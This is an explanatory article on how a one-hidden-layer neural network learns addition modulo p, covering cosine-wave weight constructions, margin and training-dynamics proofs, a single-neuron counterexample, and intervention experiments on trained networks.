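# How a one-hidden-layer neural network adds numbers modulo p

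## The open problem, the task and the network

Modular addition adds two whole numbers a and b, divides the sum by a fixed number p, called the modulus, and keeps the remainder. Modulo 5, for instance, 3 + 4 = 2, because 7 divided by 5 leaves 2. Hours on a clock add in the same way, with p = 12. A neural network can learn this operation from examples. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it gives the right answers, and nobody specifies the method in advance. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out the learned method from the weights. A network with a single layer of neurons between input and output can learn modular addition, and researchers understand this network unusually well. Its neurons mostly carry cosine waves, which reinforce one another at the correct answer.

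### Problem 3.3

In December 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, published "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", a series of posts for people looking for a first project in the field. Problem 3.3 reads "Interpret a 2L MLP (one hidden layer) trained to do modular addition". In brackets Nanda called it "very analogous to my grokking work". An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the plainest kind of neural network: layers of neurons with weights between them. "2L" counts the two sets of weights, one on each side of the hidden layer. (Other writers call the same network two-layer or one-layer, depending on what they count.)

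The earlier work studied a transformer, the architecture behind language models, which combines an MLP with attention, a mechanism that moves information between positions in the input. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) found that a one-layer transformer uses a trigonometric algorithm to add modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller account in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

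Nanda graded his problems from A to D and gave this one an A, meaning that a beginner with some preparation could finish it in a few days to two weeks, though he called the grades very rough guesses. He did not star it, as he did the problems that excited him most. The grade looks a little optimistic in light of a remark that accompanies *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability*. The remark's writer called modular addition with such a network "about as simple as you can get" but was surprised at how long people had taken to find a construction that explains it.

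Nanda called work on networks this small "interpretability on easy mode". This network has only one task, and the researcher already knows the right answer for every possible input, so a proposed explanation is much easier to check than it would be for a language model, which has to learn everything about language. Besides using small networks for practice, he suggested that researchers could reproduce a puzzling behaviour in the smallest network that shows it, work out how that network functions, and then see whether the lessons hold elsewhere. Even so, algorithmic tasks excited him less than other categories on his list, and in a later review posted beneath Nanda and Lieberum's write-up he judged this line of work "largely played out". Theorists have continued it, and *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) still treats modular arithmetic as an important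 test case for how networks learn algorithms.

Nanda advised checking, before analysing a model, that the next smallest model can't also do the task, and he listed an MLP with one hidden layer among the reductions worth trying. Problem 3.3 in effect applies this check to his own transformer, which had an attention layer followed by an MLP with 512 hidden neurons. Removing the attention leaves something close to the network of problem 3.3.

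The smaller network can do the task. Gromov (2023) published explicit weights that solve it in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, the month after the list appeared. He cites Nanda and Lieberum's write-up but not the problem list, so there is no sign that he had the list in mind. *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the problem by number and studies it with p = 113 and a hidden layer of 100 neurons.

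### From two numbers to p scores

Each input is a pair (a, b), with both numbers between 0 and p − 1, so there are p² possible inputs, or 9,409 for the common choice p = 97. The task is like filling in a p by p table whose entry in row a and column b is the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in the position for that number and 0 everywhere else. With p = 5, the number 3 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and the number 4 becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The encoding doesn't indicate that 3 is next to 4 or that 4 is larger than 3, so the network has to learn all of the structure of arithmetic from the examples.

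In Gromov's design the two vectors sit end to end, which gives 2p inputs. They feed N hidden neurons. Every neuron has one weight for each possible value of a, written u(a), and one for each possible value of b, written v(b). Multiplying a list of weights by a one-hot vector simply picks out a single weight, so for the input (3, 4) the neuron's summed input is u(3) + v(4). The neuron then applies its activation function σ to this sum. Two choices matter here: the square, and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest alone. Finally the neuron passes the result to p outputs through a third list of weights, w(c), one for each candidate answer c. Adding up the neurons gives the score, or logit, for each candidate:

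logit(c) = sum over all N neurons of w(c) · σ(u(a) + v(b))

The network's prediction is the candidate with the highest logit. Gromov's version also divides by constants that depend on the network's size, which does not change the candidates' ranking. It has no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's sum).

Each neuron has p weights for a, p for b and p for the logits, so a network of N neurons has 3Np weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) uses the same design with the square as the activation function, and treats each neuron as a point with 3p coordinates. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes a ReLU network with p = 97 and N = 256, which has 194 inputs, 97 outputs and 291 weights per neuron, or 74,496 weights in total.

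Nanda's check can be extended to a network with no hidden layer, which cannot do the task. In such a network, the logit for c is one number that depends on a and c plus another that depends on b and c. Summing the correct logits over all p² pairs counts each weight exactly once, because the correct answer takes every value once as b varies with a fixed, or as a varies with b fixed. The logits for the answer that is one too high have the same total for the same reason. But if the correct answer had the highest logit for every pair, its total would have to be larger. So the hidden layer is necessary, and so is its nonlinear activation function, since a linear one would collapse the two layers into one. A square activation shows most clearly what the nonlinearity contributes: (u + v)² = u² + v² + 2uv, where u depends on a and v on b, and the product 2uv is the only term in which a and b interact.

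### Training pairs, test pairs and grokking

Researchers do not train the network on the whole table. They pick a fraction of the pairs at random for training and hold back the rest as a test. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* uses a 30/70 split, which at p = 97 leaves about 2,823 pairs for training and 6,586 for testing. The test separates two ways of getting the training pairs right. A network could memorise them one by one, in which case it would do about as well as chance, roughly 1 in 97, on the remaining pairs. Or its weights could implement something that works for the whole table. As Gromov points out, there are p^(p²) ways to fill in such a table, and for the overwhelming majority generalisation is out of reach. (In a table of random entries, the entries on show carry no information about the missing ones.)

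Networks are usually trained by some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the training pairs. On this task, accuracy on the training pairs often reaches 100% early, while accuracy on the test pairs stays poor for a long time and then rises sharply. This delayed rise is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues credit its discovery to Alethea Power and colleagues, who reported it in small transformers in 2022. In Nanda and colleagues' main transformer, trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, test accuracy came close to 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

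Grokking depends on the conditions of training as well as on the task. When Nanda and Lieberum trained on 95% of the pairs, the errors on training and test pairs fell together. With very little data, a network only memorises. The delayed jump appears between these extremes. Results also differ on whether grokking needs regularisation, meaning any pressure during training towards simpler solutions, such as a steady shrinking of the weights. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their transformers without it. Gromov's one-hidden-layer network grokked with plain gradient descent and no regularisation, provided the training fraction was large enough. Adding regularisation only made the jump happen earlier and with less data. The two set-ups differ in architecture and optimiser, so the results don't contradict each other, but Gromov's experiment shows that grokking doesn't always require regularisation.

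### Separate and shared input weights

In the network described so far, each neuron has separate input weights, with a list u for a and an unrelated list v for b. Other researchers, as in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), use shared input weights, where each neuron applies one list to both numbers and its summed input is u(a) + u(b). Sharing reduces the number of weights from 3Np to 2Np, or from 74,496 to 49,664 for p = 97 and N = 256.

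Sharing the input layer discards the order of the inputs. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) explains that, for sums of any number of terms, the neurons then receive only the sum of the one-hot vectors, which counts how often each number occurs. The pairs (3, 4) and (4, 3) therefore become the same input. This loses nothing for addition, because a + b = b + a, and a shared network has that symmetry built in, while a separate one has to learn it.

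*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares the two designs for p = 59. In both networks, a learned table first converts each number into a list of 128 values. One network adds the two lists before passing them to the hidden layer, and the other joins them end to end. The second counts as a separate design because each hidden neuron has different weights for each list, even though both numbers go through the same table.

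The choice looks like a detail of bookkeeping. It turns out to restrict which waves a neuron can carry.

### Frequency, phase and the discrete Fourier transform

A wave on the points x = 0, 1, …, p − 1 has the form cos(2πkx/p + φ). The whole number k is its frequency, the number of cycles the wave completes as x runs through the p points. The angle φ is its phase, and changing it shifts the wave without changing its shape. Angles are in radians, so 2π is a full turn.

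Such waves suit modular addition because k is a whole number. Raising x by p adds exactly k full turns to the angle and leaves the cosine unchanged, so numbers that are equal modulo p give the same value. If each x is a point on a circle at the angle 2πkx/p, adding numbers means adding their angles. With p = 5 and k = 1, each step is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Their angles add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the angle for 2, and 2 is 3 + 4 modulo 5. With k = 2, each step is 144 degrees and the points fall in a different order around the circle, but the addition works just as well.

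Frequencies k and p − k are duplicates, because cos(2πkx/p) and cos(2π(p − k)x/p) are equal for every whole number x. For odd p, the distinct frequencies are k = 0, which gives a constant, and those from 1 to (p − 1)/2. There are therefore 48 distinct nonzero frequencies for p = 97 and 56 for p = 113.

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any list of p numbers as a sum of such waves. For p = 97 the sum consists of a constant and 48 waves, each with its own height and phase, which makes 97 adjustable numbers for the 97 entries. Two totals measure how much of frequency k a list f contains. A is the sum of f(x) cos(2πkx/p) over all x, and B is the same sum with sine in place of cosine. If f has no component at that frequency, the positive and negative products cancel and both totals are zero. Otherwise the wave has height (2/p)√(A² + B²), and its phase is the angle whose cosine is proportional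 to A and whose sine is proportional to −B.

We can apply the Fourier transform to three lists of weights for each hidden neuron: u over the values of a, v over the values of b, and w over the candidate answers c. Before training, the weights are random, so each list's transform is spread over all frequencies. If a list follows a cosine, its transform has a spike at one frequency and is close to zero at the others. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* records the phase of the strongest wave in each list, giving three angles per neuron: φ_a, φ_b and φ_out.

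The two input designs now come apart. Suppose a neuron's input weights are waves of frequency k and equal height. With shared weights the two phases are necessarily equal, φ_a = φ_b = φ, and a standard identity turns the neuron's summed input into a product:

cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + φ) = 2 cos(πk(a − b)/p) · cos(πk(a + b)/p + φ)

The second factor carries the information about a + b. The first depends only on a − b and is identical for every neuron of frequency k, so all of those neurons respond weakly where it is close to zero. With separate weights, the first factor becomes cos(πk(a − b)/p + (φ_a − φ_b)/2). Neurons with different values of φ_a − φ_b then respond weakly at different pairs, so where one neuron's response is weak, another's can be strong.

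### Would the Fourier findings carry over?

In the post containing problem 3.3, Nanda guessed that none of the Fourier findings would generalise to other problems, but that some of the insights and the general approach would.

The guess was too pessimistic for closely related tasks. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a larger model trained on compositional arithmetic. It compares the summed input of one hidden neuron, over all pairs of operands, with the form that Gromov's weights predict for frequency 11, and the match is nearly perfect. However, the paper shows only one neuron, and the task is close to the original because the model has to perform modular addition as part of it. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies a generalised addition in which each input is itself a pair of numbers. In its running example, the network adds the first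 numbers modulo 3 and the second modulo 5, and each of the 1,024 neurons again ends up with a single frequency after training. This task is also close to the original, because adding modulo 3 and modulo 5 side by side is the same operation as adding modulo 15 under different labels.

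## Constructed weights and what has been proved about them

Gromov wrote his explicit weights for a network with separate input weights and the square as its activation function. Each neuron has a frequency k and three phases:

u(a) = cos(2πka/p + φ_a)

v(b) = cos(2πkb/p + φ_b)

w(c) = cos(2πkc/p + φ_out), where φ_out = φ_a + φ_b

The construction assigns the possible frequencies to neurons in turn, repeating them when there are more neurons than frequencies. Each neuron gets its own random φ_a and φ_b. The phase-sum relation then determines φ_out, and the network cannot add modulo p without this relation.

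### From cosines to the right answer

Call the three angles A, B and C, so that the neuron's summed input is cos A + cos B and its output weight is cos C. Squaring the sum gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The angle A + B equals 2πk(a + b)/p plus a phase, so the sum a + b has now appeared, along with several things nobody wants. The output weight then multiplies all of this by cos C. Multiplying two cosines gives half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of the sum, so the neuron's contribution to the logit for c consists of nine waves. Each has the form height × cos(2πks/p + phase), where s is a combination of a, b and c:

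| s | Height | Phase when φ_out = φ_a + φ_b |
|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | ½ | 0 |
| a + b + c | ½ | 2φ_a + 2φ_b |
| a − b + c | ½ | 2φ_a |
| a − b − c | ½ | −2φ_b |
| 2a − c | ¼ | φ_a − φ_b |
| 2a + c | ¼ | 3φ_a + φ_b |
| 2b − c | ¼ | φ_b − φ_a |
| 2b + c | ¼ | φ_a + 3φ_b |
| c | 1 | φ_a + φ_b |

Only the wave in a + b − c has the same phase in every neuron. It peaks at c = a + b for every frequency, so the neurons' contributions add up there. At any other c, the different frequencies largely cancel, because the sum of cos(2πks/p) over k = 1 to (p − 1)/2 is (p − 1)/2 if s is a multiple of p and −½ otherwise. With m neurons at each frequency, this wave therefore adds m(p − 1)/4 to the correct logit and −m/4 to each of the others.

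The other eight waves have phases that vary from neuron to neuron. With random phases, their total typically grows like the square root of the number of neurons N, while the wanted total grows in proportion to N. So the solution is approximate and improves with width. Extra neurons bring no new frequencies, only more copies of the old ones with different phases. (With shared input weights φ_a = φ_b, so the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c would keep a phase of zero and survive too.)

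### An exact example with p = 5

Random phases are convenient, but evenly spaced ones can make the cancellation exact. Take p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, so that the right answer is 2. The distinct nonzero frequencies are 1 and 2. Give each of them nine neurons, whose φ_a and φ_b run over all pairs from 0, 2π/3 and 4π/3. In each of the eight unwanted waves, at least one of φ_a and φ_b has a multiplier that 3 does not divide. As that phase steps through thirds of a turn, the wave takes three evenly spaced positions and sums to zero. (Two phases half a turn apart would not be enough, because doubling them gives whole turns.)

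What remains is the wanted wave, nine times at each frequency:

logit(c) = 9 · ½ · [cos(2π(7 − c)/5) + cos(4π(7 − c)/5)]

At c = 2, both cosines are 1 and the logit is 9. At each of the other four answers, one cosine is 0.309 and the other is −0.809. Their sum is −0.5, so the logit is −2.25. These are the logits before normalisation.

At frequency 1, six of the nine neurons lower the correct logit. For example, the neuron with both phases at zero has a summed input of −0.809 + 0.309 = −0.5, which squares to 0.25, and an output weight of −0.809 at c = 2, so it lowers the correct logit by 0.20. The three neurons that raise it add 2.92, 2.29 and 0.04, and all nine contributions sum to 4.5, as they should. The cancellation does not depend on a and b, so the same 18 neurons get all 25 pairs right, with the correct logit always 11.25 above every other.

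### How many neurons random phases need

The same design for p = 97 would take nine neurons at each of 48 frequencies, or 432 in all. Random phases can manage with fewer. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports the accuracy of constructed cosine networks for p = 97, averaged over 40 random draws at each width:

| Hidden neurons | Square | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61.5% | 13.2% |
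| 64 | 95.6% | 36.5% |
| 96 | 99.7% | 58.5% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 74.8% |
| 192 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 384 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.99% |

With 96 neurons, each frequency has only about two, yet the square network gets only about 33 of the 9,409 pairs wrong. Two random phases can't cancel much between them, so most of the cancellation at this width must happen across frequencies.

ReLU needs roughly three times the width that the square does. A neuron's average contribution to the correct logit, divided by the standard deviation of that contribution, helps explain why. The paper calculates a ratio of about 0.28 for ReLU, and the same calculation gives 0.49 for the square. For a whole network the ratio grows with the square root of the width, so ReLU should need about (0.49/0.28)² ≈ 3 times as many neurons. In the table, the results for the square at 32 and 64 neurons are fairly close to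 those for ReLU at 96 and 192, respectively.

Gromov had only numerical evidence that his weights work with ReLU. Two papers from 2026 supplied proofs: *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* and Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. Both calculate a neuron's average contribution to the logit for c over random phases, and both get

4/(3π²) · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

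This is the wanted wave again, with height 0.135 instead of 0.5. ReLU produces many more unwanted waves than the square does, but they average to zero.

The first proof uses the frequencies in order, as Gromov did. The correct logit then grows in proportion to N, while the averages behind the wrong logits stay bounded, so accuracy becomes perfect as the width goes to infinity. Wang and colleagues allow any nonzero frequencies, even the same one for every neuron, provided that p is an odd prime. They prove that, for any given pair, the network is right with probability at least 1 − 2p·exp(−Nδ²/72), where δ = (4/(3π²))(1 − cos(2π/p)). This bound is very loose because it has to cover the worst choice of frequencies. For p = 97 it is above zero only when N exceeds about 4.7 billion, although 512 neurons are enough in practice.

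### Other operations

Gromov's construction can also compute f(a) + g(b) modulo p for any functions f and g, because the derivation still holds when f(a) and g(b) replace a and b in the cosines of the input weights. The output weights stay the same. One of his examples is a² + b². Relabelling the outputs lets the network compute an invertible function of the sum. Squaring is not invertible, and for (a + b)² the construction gets only about half the answers right.

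He found that the architecture can learn modular multiplication too, but he had no formula for its weights. (For prime p, discrete logarithms turn products of nonzero numbers into sums, but those sums are modulo p − 1, and zero has no logarithm. So his formula doesn't carry over as it stands.)

### Why training might prefer single frequencies

A construction proves that good weights exist, but it doesn't explain why training would find them. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, construct other weights for the square network that also get every pair right, without concentrating on a few frequencies. They use the margin to explain why training avoids such weights. The margin for one pair is the correct logit minus the highest wrong logit, and the network's margin is the smallest of these values over all pairs. Multiplying every weight by t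 multiplies the logits by t³, so comparing the margins of different networks only makes sense at a fixed overall weight size.

Morwani and colleagues measure that size with an unusual norm, called L2,3. They take the Euclidean length of each neuron's 3p weights, cube these lengths, add them up and take the cube root. Cubing matches the t³ in the logits, so scaling a neuron's weights multiplies its term in the sum and its contribution to the logits by the same factor. One large neuron and several small copies of it with the same sum of cubes therefore give the same average lead.

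One theorem covers networks with the square activation and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 384 for p = 97. Every such network with the largest possible margin on the full table has exactly the form of Gromov's weights. Each active neuron has one frequency, its three waves have equal height, and its phases obey φ_out = φ_a + φ_b. Every nonzero frequency occurs in at least one neuron.

The single frequencies come from a cubic expression. Average the correct logit's lead over the mean wrong logit across all pairs. One neuron's share of this is proportional to a sum over frequencies, in which each frequency contributes

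(height in u) × (height in v) × (height in w) × cos(φ_a + φ_b − φ_out)

The cosine is largest when the phase-sum relation holds, and the norm limits the total of the squared heights. If a neuron splits that total equally between two frequencies, each height falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of about 2.83. The two products then add up to about 71% of what one frequency would give, so a neuron does better with a single frequency. The rest of the proof combines such neurons into a network where every pair has the same margin and all wrong answers score equally.

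The p = 5 example is a network of this kind. Its lead of 11.25, divided by the cube of its L2,3 norm, is 0.0304, which equals the theorem's maximum, √(2/27)/(√p(p − 1)), at p = 5.

Colin Wei and colleagues proved a general theorem about training with a penalty on the norm of the weights. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the weights that minimise the error plus the penalty approach the maximum margin. But gradient descent need not reach those weights. The penalty also has to use the L2,3 norm, while ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. Because the theorem assumes the full table, it can't explain how a network generalises from part of it. It also doesn't cover ReLU. Liu and Lu (2026) note in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* that there is no explicit solution for trained ReLU networks, although their dominant frequencies roughly match the cosine solution.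 The input weights themselves can look more like square waves.

The margin result is more relevant to ordinary training than you would expect from its special norm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows that when the weights are very small, reducing the usual cross-entropy loss is approximately the same as increasing the average lead of the correct logit, which is the quantity in the cubic expression above.

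### Competition between frequencies

The same paper follows the weights through the early part of training. Its proofs assume the square activation, the full table, shared input weights and very small initial weights. With small weights the network's predictions are close to uniform, so no neuron's output has much effect on how another neuron changes. Inside a neuron, the frequencies don't interact either. Each has an input height α, an output height β and a misalignment D = φ_a + φ_b − φ_out, and to a good approximation

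dα/dt = 2p·α·β·cos D

dβ/dt = p·α²·cos D

The misalignment moves towards zero faster when the heights are larger. A well-aligned frequency grows, and its growth and alignment speed each other up.

Because the growth rates depend on products of heights, a small initial difference in height becomes decisive. Suppose two frequencies are already aligned, with α = √2·β in each, and one starts 10% higher than the other. Then dβ/dt = 2pβ² for both, and when the taller one diverges in these equations, the other is only 11 times its original height. Real weights don't become infinite, because the approximation fails once they are no longer small, but by then one frequency clearly dominates the neuron.

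The paper calls this a lottery ticket mechanism, in which each frequency's ticket is its initial size and phase alignment. In simulations that vary both, frequencies that start larger and better aligned end up larger. The proof covers only the case where all frequencies start at the same size. In that case, the frequency with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate, with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows.

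This proof does not cover networks with separate input weights, such as Gromov's. Wang and colleagues derive similar equations for that design, again for small initial weights, but with weight decay and a smooth activation function that has a quadratic part near zero. The first frequency to grow rapidly in a neuron becomes dominant, and φ_a + φ_b − φ_out tends to zero as it does. If no frequency grows soon enough, weight decay shrinks all the neuron's weights toward zero. To test the equations, they trained 50 neurons on the full table modulo 7 with GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and in 93% of those it was the one the simplified equations had predicted from the same starting weights.

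These results concern competition inside a neuron, whereas *Alternating Gradient Flows* considers the order in which a whole network acquires its frequencies. For square networks with small initial weights, it predicts that the frequencies with the largest Fourier coefficients come first. The prediction relies on a simplified model of training, and the general link between that model and actual gradient descent is unproved.

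The square activation is a significant restriction. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports that square networks often train unstably, because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the rest, while ReLU networks reliably develop the expected waves. But the paper proves much less about ReLU. If a ReLU neuron already has a single frequency k, a training step also adds components at multiples of k, by an amount that falls off as 1/r² for the r-th multiple. The single-frequency pattern therefore survives approximately, but the proof doesn't explain how a ReLU neuron with random weights would reach it.

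### The single-neuron counterexample

The mathematician Lionel Levine considered the smallest possible case, a single ReLU neuron trained on the full table with cross-entropy and no weight decay. He asked whether its weights almost surely end up with a single frequency if at least one pair activates the neuron at the start. In August 2026 *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* showed that the answer is no for every prime p ≥ 5.

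The main construction uses input weights for which only the pair (0, 0) gives a positive summed input, and a negative output weight for c = 0. The neuron is therefore active only on (0, 0), where it lowers the logit of the correct answer, 0. Training both corrects the output weight and reduces the neuron's input for that pair. If the output weight starts out negative enough, the input reaches zero first. The ReLU then outputs zero for every pair, so the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing.

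Apart from a constant, each of the three frozen weight lists is a single spike at 0. A spike contains all frequencies equally, so each frequency has a share of 2/(p − 1), or about 2% for p = 97. The failure also occurs for all starting points close enough to this one, so it has a positive probability under random Gaussian weights. In a variant from the paper's appendix, which the author developed with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, the neuron stays active forever but memorises one entry of the table. Its weights again contain all frequencies equally.

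This refutes the claim that training forces every initially active ReLU neuron towards one frequency. It doesn't contradict the theorems above, because Morwani and colleagues' theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, and the frequency-competition proof uses the square activation, which has no region where a neuron's output stays at zero. A single ReLU neuron also couldn't solve the task. The probability of failure is positive but may be small. The construction starts from a neuron that responds to exactly one of the p² pairs, whereas a neuron with random Gaussian weights responds to about half of them on average, and the proof doesn't estimate how often the failure happens. The question is still open for activation functions such as softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, because softplus is positive everywhere and so a neuron using it can't switch off completely.

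## Measurements and interventions on trained networks

Training doesn't necessarily produce the weights derived on paper to solve the task. Gromov compared the two in networks with the square activation, trained with either plain gradient descent or AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay. The plain gradient descent runs used no regularisation, so weight decay can't have produced the pattern in those networks.

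### Gromov's evidence and an objection to it

After grokking, the weights were periodic under both plain gradient descent and AdamW. When a network had more neurons than frequencies, the same frequencies appeared several times with different phases. For each neuron, Gromov calculated φ_a + φ_b − φ_out, which is zero if the phase-sum relation holds. Histograms of these values had a strong peak near zero, whereas unrelated phases would give a flat histogram. The peak was sharper under AdamW than under plain gradient descent.

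He then took the Fourier transform, over all pairs (a, b), of the logit for the answer 6 modulo 97. In the constructed network, it has strong peaks for a + b = 6 and weak ones for unwanted combinations such as 2a = 6 and a − b = 6, which random phases suppress only partly. In the trained network, it has only the peaks for a + b = 6. Training apparently arranged the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they do with random phases, which would also explain why trained networks reach 100% accuracy at smaller widths than constructed ones.

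Gromov tracked the pattern during training with the inverse participation ratio. He took the Fourier transform of a neuron's input weights, scaled the components so that their squares summed to 1, and added their fourth powers. The result is 1 for a single component and 1/n for n equal components. Under AdamW, the average over neurons rose slowly from the start of training and faster as grokking began. It kept rising quickly after test accuracy reached 100%, then levelled off somewhat below the value for the exact cosine weights. The trained weights therefore still contained some noise, which more training and more data reduced.

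Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that Gromov had shown only that the weights are roughly single-frequency, and that it would take much more to establish that the network uses his algorithm and not a different one. This undersells his evidence a little, because the phase histogram tests the relation on which the formula depends. But they were right that his evidence was incomplete. He measured the trained weights but did not change a trained network to test whether the waves produce its answers, and the remaining noise could in principle matter too. Two papers from 2026 report such interventions, both on ReLU networks.

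### Swapping the activation function

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs modulo 23, using the same weights for both inputs. After training, each neuron had one frequency, and all 11 frequencies appeared in the network. Cosines with the frequency and phase taken from each neuron's Fourier transform fitted its weights almost exactly. Because the two inputs share weights, the phase-sum relation becomes φ_out = 2φ_a, and the measured phases matched it closely.

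The phases of neurons with the same frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle. To check this, the paper averages the sines and cosines of φ_a, 2φ_a, 3φ_a and 4φ_a over those neurons, and all the averages are close to zero. The multiples 2 and 4 matter most because most of the unwanted waves in a network with shared weights have a phase of ±2φ_a or ±4φ_a. Even spacing cancels these waves. The neurons' waves also had similar heights, so no single neuron dominated.

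The loss depends strongly on how widely the phases are spread. In constructed networks with 128 neurons, confining the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss from about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 4.82.

After training, the researchers replaced ReLU with other functions without changing the weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴, x⁸ and eˣ. It fell to 4.1% with x and 3.6% with x³, which is no better than guessing among the 23 possible answers.

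When two neurons have the same frequency and input phases half a turn apart, their summed inputs have the same size and opposite signs for any pair of numbers. Their output phases differ by a full turn, so their output weights are identical. An odd activation function such as x³ gives the two neurons opposite outputs, so their contributions to every logit cancel. An even function, which has the same value at x and −x, gives them equal outputs, so their contributions add.

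ReLU is the sum of an odd part and an even part, ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x|. When the phases are evenly spread, the odd part cancels across the network and only the even part contributes to the output. The function eˣ is a good substitute for ReLU because it also has an even part.

The even part must still produce a wave in a + b. Each neuron's summed input is proportional to cos θ, with θ = πk(a + b)/p + φ_a, so this wave must be in 2θ. Squaring cos θ produces one, as in Gromov's construction, and so does taking its absolute value, since the Fourier series of |cos θ| contains the term (4/(3π)) cos 2θ.

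Replacing ReLU with x² did not ruin the network's answers. It should have if the network had relied on the exact places where ReLU switches on and off, for instance to store individual table entries. This result is much better evidence about the mechanism than a good fit to the weights. The explanation in terms of phases also correctly separates the replacement functions that work from those that fail.

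In networks with shared weights, the swap leaves the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c in place. The paper proves that with the square activation and perfectly balanced phases, these waves add two peaks to the logits, at c = 2a and c = 2b. For the pair (3, 4), the correct peak is at 7 and the extra ones are at 6 and 8. The extra peaks are half as tall as the correct one, so the prediction is still right.

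The training set contained every pair, so the experiment does not measure accuracy on unseen pairs. It also cannot identify the shape of the waves, because the half-turn argument only requires a wave that changes sign after half a cycle, as both square waves and cosines do.

### Square waves and rebuilt networks

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* found that the input weights of most neurons are roughly square waves. They alternate between a high and a low level, with intermediate values only near the changes of sign. The networks have 256 ReLU neurons with separate input weights and learned from 30% of the pairs modulo 97, under AdamW with strong weight decay. The results cover 15 random seeds.

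The paper scores each neuron's periodicity by dividing the largest Fourier component of its input weights by the average component. Random weights score between 2 and 3. After training, neurons scored either above 7.5 or below 5. In the three seeds with reported counts, about 233 of the 256 neurons scored above 7.5. Switching off all the low-scoring neurons changed accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points on average. In each high-scoring neuron, the three weight lists had the same dominant frequency. Across these neurons, the correlation between φ_out and φ_a + φ_b was 0.9986, so the phase-sum relation holds even when the input weights are not cosines.

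The main intervention rebuilds each network by replacing every neuron's 291 weights with ideal waves defined by four numbers. The procedure reads these numbers, one frequency and three phases, off the original weights. It gives all waves the same height and sets all biases to zero.

The paper also applies the test to networks that failed to generalise because some of their training pairs had wrong answers. These are the average accuracies on unseen pairs:

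| Wrong training answers | Trained network | Rebuilt: cosines throughout | Rebuilt: square-wave inputs, cosine outputs | Rebuilt: square waves throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.92% | 98.40% |
| 10% | 55.18% | 99.37% | 99.45% | 95.86% |
| 20% | 5.23% | 98.15% | 98.47% | 93.26% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 94.32% | 95.82% | 88.75% |

As a control, the paper applies the same procedure to random weights. The rebuilt networks get about 1 in 97 pairs right, which is chance, so giving every neuron a clean wave of a single frequency is not enough to produce the right answers. The difference between the trained and random networks must come from the phases. The procedure reads φ_out from the output weights and never forces it to equal φ_a + φ_b, so the trained network must already contain that relation.

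For the clean networks, this largely answers the objection from Yip and colleagues. Frequencies and phases alone reproduce the trained network's accuracy without the noise around the waves.

A noisy network that gets 0.4% of unseen pairs right is not successfully running the addition algorithm. Its weights contain usable waves, but also whatever it learned in order to reproduce the wrong answers, which evidently outweighs the waves' effect on the output. Rebuilding removes this interfering part.

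The paper repeats the training with other activation functions. The phase-sum relation holds for the square and for GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU. The test fails with tanh, an odd function. The trained networks reach 99.6% accuracy, but the rebuilt ones reach only 0.8%. In some tanh neurons φ_out is φ_a + φ_b, and in others it is half a turn away from that sum.

The paper leaves this for future work, but the activation swap suggests an explanation. Rebuilding sets the biases to zero, and tanh without a bias has no even part, so the rebuilt network must fail as x³ did. In the trained network, a bias can shift tanh away from its point of symmetry and give it an even part, whose sign depends on the sign of the bias. A negative even part could explain the extra half turn.

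### Cosines or square waves?

Rebuilding the clean networks with cosines gives 99.96% accuracy, and rebuilding them with square-wave inputs gives 99.92%, which is too close to show which waveform the networks learned. Square-wave inputs do better in the noisiest networks, but only by 1.5 percentage points.

The constructed networks for p = 97 also do a little better with ReLU when square waves replace the cosines in their input weights. Accuracy rises from 36.5% to 44.5% at 64 neurons, but by 512 neurons it is close to 100% either way. With the square activation, the same change lowers accuracy at 64 neurons from 95.6% to 80.2%. The gain with ReLU could lead training to favor square waves, although it almost disappears in wide networks.

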